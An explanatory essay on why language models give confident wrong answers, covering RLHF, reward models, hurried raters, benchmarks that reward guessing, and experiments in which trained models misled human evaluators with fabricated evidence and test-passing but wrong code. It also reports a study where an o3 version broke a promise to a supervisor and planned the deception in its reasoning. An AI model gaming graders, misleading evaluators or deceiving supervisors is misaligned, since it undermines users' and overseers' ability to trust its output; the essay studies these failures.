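# Misleading outputs from AI models that do not know the truth

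## Lies, honest mistakes and answers given without knowing

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots and AI assistants run on language models, and they sometimes give wrong answers that people believe. Wrong answers can arise in quite different ways, and a hypothetical example helps to distinguish them.

Suppose three online shops sell a camera that is not waterproof, and a customer asks each shop's AI assistant whether it is. All three assistants reply that the camera is fully waterproof and fine for snorkelling. The first shop gave its assistant the correct specification, which rules out any contact with water. At the second, somebody mistyped the specification, so the assistant's data sheet lists the camera as waterproof. The third shop gave its assistant no information about water but trained it on customer ratings, and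 customers rate a yes more highly than "I don't know".

A lie is an assertion that the speaker believes to be false, and many accounts add that the speaker must intend to deceive. If a program can lie at all, the assistant with the correct specification lied. The assistant with the mistyped data sheet made an honest mistake. The uninformed assistant's reply was neither a lie nor an honest mistake. It was what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

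The three replies look identical to the customer, but they differ in how they can be put right. Correcting the data sheet fixes the honest mistake. The lying assistant already has the correct data, so an investigator could in principle find it and compare it with the reply. The uninformed assistant has no entry, right or wrong, to find or correct. Supplying the missing specification might help, but only if the assistant's answers depend on specifications at all. Its reply would still be bullshit even if the camera happened to be waterproof and the reply was therefore true.

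### Next-word training

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be a piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. This procedure has no separate signal for truth, so a falsehood that appears often in the text becomes probable in the same way as a fact that does.

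Pretraining produces a program that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model with pretraining only. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush and then, without stopping, with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

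Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing errors from the training text would not be enough to prevent a model from producing falsehoods. Any language model can be used to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by counting as valid those it gives more than a certain probability. Suppose this sorting method is tested on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. If there are far more possible false statements than true ones, and the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text, then the share of errors in what the model writes must be at least about twice the sorting method's error rate.

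Spelling follows patterns, so the judge can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones and the model seldom misspells, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues derive that, in a simplified setting, the rate of invented facts is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least roughly a fifth of birthdays wrong. Whether an obscure camera survives water is more like a birthday than a spelling.

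That result covers models that have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to say that it does not know, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable. But most leaderboards discourage this by marking "I don't know" as wrong, so a guess can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues point to SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of it wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

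### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant by first training it on many examples of questions with good answers. The standard next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model so that its outputs get higher ratings from people, or from a second model trained to imitate those ratings.

The first is to collect the ratings. Typically a rater sees one prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer.

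Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these ratings, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every answer that the next step needs. In the usual form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the reward model gives each answer a score r. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points higher. Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

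That step optimises the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus (1/β) × KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A large β makes this penalty small and lets the policy move further to increase the reward.

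That formula has no term for correctness, which matters only to the extent that raters noticed it and the reward model learned it from their choices. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that developers give raters, often without saying which: standing in for the developers' judgement, giving evidence about some fact, and deciding with some authority of their own how a system should behave. A rater told only to pick the answer she prefers may not be giving evidence about any fact.

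RLHF can also improve truthfulness. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites tests on which training with human feedback did so, along with the concern that reward models are imperfect stand-ins for truth. Lambert stresses that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. But this method can't be used for much of what people ask an assistant, because a program can't check the answers.

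### How raters read

How well the ratings track truth depends on how people produce them. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked what 300 raters read while comparing 1,000 pairs of answers. The text was blurred, and raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Many decided before they had finished reading. They skipped about 16 words of the answer they chose and about 22 of the one they rejected, mostly near the end, even though the answers were only around 140 words long.

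Some of that skipping is harmless, since any reader skips "a" and "the". Raters who read less also did not disagree with each other more. This is only limited reassurance, because two raters who both skip the last lines will agree with each other and miss the same mistake.

Expertise does not obviously remove the problem. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had 51 practising lawyers compare AI-written legal work of deliberately different quality. The lawyers could spend up to 20 minutes on an evaluation, but the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. They picked the better version 66.9% of the time, well above chance. The researchers then rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the original advantage over chance was associated with length. Yang and colleagues caution that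 this need not be a bias, as good legal work may have to be long to cover the awkward cases, but length is also easier to notice than a misread clause.

There is even less control over how unpaid volunteers judge answers. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people short of time overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to reward the same features.

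### Reward hacking, hallucination and sycophancy

Three terms are common in discussions of these errors. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the developers meant it to measure. A hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues use the word, is a confident, plausible falsehood. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its output to what pleases the user even when the output is wrong, which is roughly how *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) summarizes the term's use in AI research. Shapira and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean that the model endorses a view the user has stated or implied.

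The uninformed camera assistant's reply can be called a hallucination because of its words, sycophancy because of the customer's hopes, and reward hacking because of the training that produced it. But these terms don't distinguish bullshit from lies and honest mistakes, since the lying assistant and the honestly mistaken one also give confident, plausible, false replies that please the customer.

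Not every agreeable answer is a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, and finds that raters favour agreement less than is usually assumed. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used set of ratings, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another set, Community Alignment, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. "People reward flattery" is therefore too crude an explanation of where sycophancy starts, although some of the data do show a preference for agreement.

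### What it could mean for a model to know something

The camera case relied on one assistant "knowing" the truth and another not. Applying this everyday distinction to a language model requires a definition of belief. A workable one is an internal state that tracks whether a claim is true and guides what the model does. Researchers dispute whether models have such states.

Both halves of the definition matter. Suppose the lying assistant calls the camera waterproof, then recommends an underwater housing when the customer mentions diving. Something in the system is tracking the camera's weakness and shaping the advice, despite the assistant's earlier claim. The uninformed assistant would show no such pattern, and its advice would change with the wording of the question.

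The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein, whose conditions appear in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), propose a stricter test for whether a model's state counts as a belief. They require, roughly, accuracy (the state is usually right), coherence (it fits with the model's other beliefs), uniformity (it works the same way across subjects) and use (it affects what the model does). A single statement by the model cannot show whether any of these conditions is met. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a more relaxed approach from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which grants a system a belief to the extent that doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

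That version can be tested directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They asked about each case in 16 ways, requesting probabilities, decisions or bets. If the model holds a belief about the case, one number, its degree of belief, should predict all 16 responses. For the most capable models, that number correctly ranked responses the researchers had held back about 80 to 95% of the time. It predicted weaker models' responses much less well.

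This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, at least in problems like these. It does not show that a model has a belief about everything it can be asked. Smolin and Wilder's prompts contained real evidence, such as a patient's data or the transcript of a game, so the models were like an assistant with a data sheet.

What a model believes may also differ from one output to the next. Many current models write out some reasoning before they reply, and chance affects what they write. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, produce several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. It is therefore imprecise to say that "the model knows" something, because a belief may depend on the text in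 one particular run and be absent from another run of the same model.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly sometimes suggests that it never had a belief about the answer. According to Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI*, a chatbot asked for Adam Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call this confabulation, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such conflicting answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Consistent answers, however, don't reliably show that a model has one. An assistant that has learned from thousands of ratings that customers like to hear yes may give that answer every time it is asked about a camera, without any belief about the camera.

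A case like that raises two questions. The first is what makes such an answer convincing, and especially whether training on approval makes wrong answers more persuasive, which Wen and colleagues tested on human evaluators. The second is what anybody can do about it. A natural way to catch a dishonest model is to search its internals for the truth it left out of its answer, and it is far from clear what should replace that search when the model doesn't know the truth.

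## How training on approval favours errors that look right

### Three rewards

A shop that trains its assistant on customer ratings wants true answers about its cameras. But it collects ratings from customers in a hurry, and it usually trains the assistant on a second model's predictions of those ratings. Wen and colleagues treat correctness, the customer's rating and the predicted rating as three separate rewards, each of which assigns a number to a question and its answer.

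R* is correctness, or more generally whatever the developers really want. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, sometimes several per answer, which is impractical for every output in training. R-human is the judgment of one person with limited time. R-train is the score the training algorithm uses, normally the output of a reward model.

Human raters can give a wrong answer a high score, because hurried raters miss mistakes. The reward used in training inherits their weaknesses and adds errors of its own. On many outputs, the raters' scores and the training reward both match the answer's actual correctness, and training does what the developers hoped. But when a wrong answer gets a high training reward, training pushes the model towards it as strongly as it would towards a right answer with the same score, because the algorithm receives only the score.

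People can usually spot the damage when a model exploits a gap between R-train and R-human. Wen and colleagues describe a model whose developers rewarded its summaries for sharing words with reference summaries. The model scored well with barely readable summaries, which a person would have rejected on reading. A gap between R-human and R* is more dangerous because the error convinces the people who are supposed to catch it.

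Human raters are harder for a model to exploit than the reward model, R-train, because only R-train scores the model's outputs during training. A trick that raises the R-train score has to work on people as well to mislead the raters. Wen and colleagues expected that it often would, since R-train learned from human judgements, and their experiments on reading comprehension and programming support this.

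OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately created a gap between the reward used in training and the intended reward by training a model with a weaker model as its judge. During training, the model's accuracy rose according to the weak judge but fell according to a stronger evaluator. Because the judges were models, the experiment can't show whether people would have believed the answers.

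### The optimum of training with a penalty

In an idealised case, it is possible to calculate exactly how far training moves a model towards high-scoring outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the penalty for moving away from the starting model as β × KL, where the previous section had (1/β) × KL, so a small β now means a weak penalty. The policy that maximises the average reward minus this penalty is

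π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is one possible output. π_old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y, and π_new(y | x) is the probability after training. r(x, y) is the reward for that output. exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Z(x) is the sum of π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is the same for every output to a given prompt, so each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

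The exponential comes from the penalty. At the optimum, moving a small amount of probability from one output to another cannot increase the total reward minus the penalty, so adding a small amount must have the same effect for every output. Per unit of probability, that effect is the reward minus the extra penalty, or r − β × log(π_new/π_old), apart from a constant. Setting this equal for all outputs and solving for π_new gives the formula.

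For any two outputs A and B, the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 in A's favour multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148.

Developers keep the penalty because, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, it stops the policy from straying too far from the outputs on which the reward model is accurate, and from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. It assumes that training can set the probability of every output to every prompt independently, whereas an actual model uses the same parameters for all of them. Shapira and colleagues point out that the usual algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), approximate this optimum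 if they run for long enough on a sufficiently flexible model.

### A model that can change its style but not its accuracy

Suppose a shop's AI assistant answers many questions about products whose specifications it doesn't have. It can phrase an answer tentatively ("I think it's waterproof") or assertively ("It's fully waterproof, so you can take it snorkelling with complete confidence"). It can't tell which of its answers are right, and 40% of its answers in each style are right.

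In this invented example, the raters check each answer quickly. They approve plain answers 80% of the time when the answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. They approve assertive answers 90% of the time when the answer is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. For simplicity, also assume that the reward model predicts the raters' approval perfectly, so that R-train equals R-human on average and the only gap is between R-human and R*.

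Because the assistant picks a style without knowing whether the answer is right, what matters is the average approval of each style:

- Plain: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44
- Assertive: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78

The assertive style scores 0.34 higher. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an assertive answer by exp(3.4), or about 30. If the assistant starts with an even mix of the two styles, about 97% of its answers will be assertive after training.

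Approval rises from 61% to about 77%, but correctness stays at 40%. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rises from 45% to about 68%. A developer who watched only approval would think the assistant had improved.

Most of the assertive style's advantage comes from wrong answers. It raises approval by 10 points on right answers, which are 40% of the total, and by 50 points on wrong answers, which are 60%. Right answers therefore add 4 points to overall approval, and wrong answers add 30. If raters had approved wrong answers equally often in both styles, training would have favoured the assertive style only slightly.

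The size of the shift depends on the penalty and the starting share of assertive answers. If β were 1 instead of 0.1, the assertive share would rise only from 50% to 58%. If β were 0.1 but the share started at 1%, it would rise to about 23%.

Assertive answers scored higher on average, so training made them more common. The result is misleading only because the raters made mistakes. The assistant has no beliefs about whether an answer is true, so the calculation uses none. It also doesn't use any intention to persuade or any idea that raters exist.

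Shapira and colleagues prove the general version of this for any trait that an output either has or lacks, such as being assertive, long, in agreement with the user or correct. Training to the optimum makes the trait more common exactly when the average value of exp(reward/β), under the starting model, is higher for outputs with the trait than for outputs without it. When the penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing average rewards, as in the example, but when it is weak, a few outputs with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction of the change.

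They also tested the prediction on agreement with a user's mistake. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but the replies that agreed scored higher for roughly 30 to 40% of them.

Shapira and colleagues then used a method called best-of-N, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger N produced more agreement with the mistake on prompts where the scores favoured agreement, and less where they favoured correction. This clearly shows that selection can increase agreement without relying on the model's beliefs, because best-of-N does not change the model that writes the answers or what it knows about the question.

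### If the model can tell right from wrong

The example changes a good deal if the assistant has an internal signal that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it starts with the same 40% accuracy because it has not been using the signal, but training can now favour right answers over wrong ones. There are now four kinds of output instead of two. The raters are as careless as before, so the rewards are the same approval rates. Plain answers get 0.8 when right and 0.2 when wrong, and assertive answers get 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong. Applying the formula to the four kinds gives the third row of this table.

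| Case | Assertive answers | Correct answers | Approved answers | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 61% | 45% |
| Trained, cannot tell right from wrong | 97% | 40% | 77% | 68% |
| Trained, can tell | 77% | 87% | 85% | 70% |
| Trained, can tell, but raters approve 90% of all assertive answers | 87% | 48% | 89% | 90% |

Correctness rises from 40% to 87%, even though the raters are no better. They only had to prefer right answers to wrong ones within each style, and the assistant had to be able to act on the difference. The remaining errors are rarer but slightly harder to catch than those of the assistant that can't tell right answers from wrong ones, because nearly all of them are assertive.

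In the last row, the assistant can tell right answers from wrong ones, but correctness still reaches only 48%. Raters approve assertive answers 90% of the time whether they are right or wrong, so a right answer in that style has no advantage. The assistant has the information it needs to do better, but training does little to reward using it. The information is there for an investigator to find, whereas the assistant in the second row does not have it.

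In the example, right answers get higher approval than wrong ones in both styles, so training does reward truth. The uninformed assistant cannot collect this reward because it cannot tell which answers would earn it. The common claim that training never pushes a model towards the truth is therefore too strong. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes this claim when it argues that RLHF creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient".

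Better grading only partly helps such an assistant. If the raters are replaced with a checker that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, both styles earn 0.4 on average and the mix stays even. This usefully removes the pressure towards assertiveness, but the assistant is still wrong 60% of the time.

A model can move between these rows during training, and it can be in different rows for different questions. Rewarding right answers to a question can teach a model the answer to that question, and sometimes a method that works on others, so it may begin in the second row and move towards the third. This is plausible for mathematics, but much less so for the specifications of a camera that appears nowhere in the training data. Shapira and colleagues note that optimisation has little to select from when a model hardly ever varies its answer. If the model is confident of a fact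 and gives it almost every time, whatever the user suggests, a reward for agreeing will not change its answer much.

### When a blank scores the same as a mistake

Grading can also encourage errors that look right even when the grader isn't fooled. Most leaderboards mark "I don't know" as wrong, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., OpenAI, 2025) shows that this rewards guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while a blank earns 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even a guess at a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

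"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two models that know the same things. Model A answers "I don't know" when it is unsure, while Model B always guesses. Suppose that both know 60 of the answers on a 100-question test and that guesses are right 10% of the time. Model A scores 60. Model B scores 64 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, even though it made 36 errors and Model A made none.

The guesses also tend to look like knowledge. A marker who wants a date gives no credit for "sometime in autumn", so the best guess is a specific one such as "30 September". Kalai and colleagues remark that students make specific guesses in written exams too. Some exam boards have responded by deducting marks for errors. The American SAT used to do this, and India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, does or has done so.

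Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A correct answer gets 1 point, "I don't know" gets 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so the expected score from answering is above zero exactly when the confidence p exceeds the threshold t. Each error loses 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. At a threshold of 50%, Model B's score on the hypothetical test drops from 64 to 28, while Model A's stays at 60.

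If developers use the same marking as a training reward, the formula for the optimum also applies. A guess that is right 10% of the time gets an average reward of 0.1, and a blank gets 0. With β at 0.1, a model that started by guessing half the time when unsure would end up guessing 73% of the time. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the average reward for a guess is −0.8, and the model would almost never guess when unsure.

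Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark answers and can give partial credit, but its scoring guide suggests that admitting ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing an invented fact.

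The argument is that benchmarks encourage guessing indirectly, because developers consider the scores when they adjust their models and choose which version to release. This is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives and doesn't measure how much guessing benchmarks have caused. The argument is more direct where the training data use the same scoring, and OpenAI says its earlier work found datasets that reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty.

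Guessing, like assertiveness in the camera example, requires no belief about the answer. But to follow the penalty rule, a model needs a measure of its own confidence that matches how often it is right. Models often have this to some degree after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and they warn that later training can disturb the match. They suggest testing for the match by setting different confidence thresholds and checking whether the model's error rate changes as it should. A model with no usable measure of confidence could learn to abstain more often in general, but it could not pick out the questions it was likely to get wrong.

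### Learning what the grader wants

So far the model has not needed any idea that somebody is grading it, but a capable model may acquire one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, distinguish this from getting high rewards, which a model can do without any internal representation of reward, as the camera assistant did.

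The two kinds of model usually behave alike, so the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that presented a claim as true. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and another copy's stated the reverse. If the copies tend to write whichever marks they believe the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

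The method depends on setting the grader's preference against someone else's. In early trials, the researchers gave models documents about only one party's preference. Some models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so the researchers could not tell from a change in behaviour whom the model was trying to please.

The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but weaker or uncertain on some others.

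The most striking results came from the promise task, in which the model needed a restricted tool to finish a piece of programming but could get access only by promising a supervisor never to use it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. It broke its promise 9% of the time when the grader was said to reward honesty and the leaders to want the task finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

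The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so that figure does not show that the documents made it dishonest. Coming to believe that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, which is good evidence that its honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

Two other models gave similar results. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained them to cheat on programming tests. On one of the coding-style choices, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model built on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the one built on Kimi K2.5. Still, the evidence that ordinary training increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The grader in the documents was also an automatic one for code, and Højmark and colleagues did not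 test whether training on human approval has the same effect.

Knowing what a grader wants is different from knowing whether an answer is true. The tests with quotation marks show this, because either kind of mark works in the programming language, so there is no truth for the model to know or hide. In the promise task, the model did have the relevant fact. In one example the researchers selected, the model wrote in its reasoning that it planned to make the promise and then use the tool anyway, and it called this deception. That is much closer to a lie than anything the camera assistant did.

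Suppose an assistant that answers customers' questions about a camera became a reward-seeker and learned that customers like to hear yes. This belief about customers would be accurate, and it would guide the assistant's answers. If training convinced the assistant that customers now preferred a no, it would start telling them that the camera was not waterproof. The new answer would be correct, but the assistant would know no more about the camera than before.

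## Experiments on whether RLHF teaches models to convince people of wrong answers

The camera assistant's numbers were invented, but Wen and colleagues tested whether approval also rises without a matching rise in correctness in real models. They asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, and compared those judgments with the correct answers.

Wen and colleagues call this U-Sophistry (the U stands for "unintended"). In most earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had produced the behaviour on purpose, by telling a model to deceive people, training it on bad examples or giving it a reward they knew it could exploit. Wen and colleagues wanted to find out whether a model would become misleading without anyone trying to make it so. They presented the results at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Other researchers have since found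 serious problems with how the models were trained.

### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question comes with four answers, and three to five people with no time limit decided which was correct. Wen and colleagues kept the correct answer and the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to pick one of the two and write an argument for it.

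The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult algorithmic problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a particular input and check its output. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

Both models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B to imitate 531 answers and arguments from an earlier experiment on debate, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to imitate 2,148 correct programs. They then trained these starting models further with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm mentioned in the previous section.

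### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task. They trained a task-specific one on 8,525 verdicts from people who had no time limit to judge answers and arguments like those the model would write. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users type in a prompt and choose the better of two answers.

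The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they based the reward on how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. Those evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided large or complicated inputs. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. A test counted as simpler if more of the starting model's programs passed it.

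This substitute matched human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Still, the reinforcement learning on programming used no human ratings, so it is RLHF only in a loose sense.

### Forty-five evaluators with a time limit

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the programming task, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers. After a practice round, they dropped readers who did badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model wrote, and programmers who were careless or appeared to be submitting ChatGPT's work.

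Readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but that was not nearly enough time to read all 5,000 tokens. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Everyone rated their confidence that the output was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. Correct verdicts earned more money ($3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task).

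The researchers drew 250 questions from each dataset. Evaluators did not know which model had produced an output, and nobody judged the same question twice. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the comparison is between wrong answers to the same questions.

### Results

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, but the verdicts changed considerably.

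| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers had an error rate of 58.5%, so they would have made fewer mistakes by tossing a coin than by reading the passage and the argument.

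The table also shows, indirectly, where the extra approval came from. Approving more wrong outputs raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while approving more right outputs raises approval and lowers the error rate by the same amount. If correctness stays constant, the contribution of wrong outputs is therefore half the sum of the two increases. On programming, this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, which is essentially the whole rise in approval. On the reading task with the general reward, wrong answers contributed 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, they contributed 10.8 points, but readers also approved fewer right answers, which took away 4.8 points.

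Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators or reduced effort could explain the higher average error rates. The error rate rose for 71% of individual readers with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and 90% of the programmers, so the increase was not confined to a few people. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each reading setup), as one would expect with 10 people. The evaluators also did not put less effort into checking the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes on both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

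The researchers also trained models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not depend on the argument, and the arguments were so unconvincing that evaluators often said they were unsure. This is good evidence that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning alone, caused the effect.

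### What fooled the evaluators

Both the starting model and the trained model made up evidence on the reading task. The trained model made up better evidence than the starting model, whose inventions were sometimes nonsense or supported the answer it was arguing against. When asked about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and the evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

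In other cases the trained model quoted real fragments of the text that appeared to support its answer. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. Both models wrongly answered that they were aliens and quoted the story. An evaluator rejected the starting model's quotation as irrelevant but thought the trained model had supplied the evidence needed. Looking up a quotation doesn't expose this kind of error, because the words are in the passage.

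The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which a reader can notice without knowing the passage. Training mostly removed these contradictions, so readers lost an easy way to spot a wrong answer.

The programming examples are similar. In one, cinema tickets cost 25 roubles and everyone in the queue holds a single note worth 25, 50 or 100. The program must decide whether a clerk who starts with no money can give everybody change. The starting model's program looked up the notes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and the evaluator easily found the bug. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious mistake and passed all five tests the evaluator wrote.

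On another problem, the trained model's program passed all four of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The evaluator was 100% confident that the program was correct. The starting model's program passed none of the benchmark's tests, but it did not mislead the evaluator, because it failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

Sometimes the evaluator accepted the worse of two wrong programs. In one pair, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The better program had a clear structure, so the evaluator could see that it did not handle one of the conditions. The worse program was hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on three tests, and the program passed all three. The researchers selected these examples, but the trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more complicated control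 flow.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. It need not have learned anything about people. Training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the evaluators also wrote simple tests. A program that handles simple inputs correctly and fails on difficult ones would pass both sets of tests.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the models became misleading through ordinary training. Intending to build on the study, they reran the reading experiment with the general reward and the original code. The reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published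 also favored one letter, answering B to 88.5% of questions.

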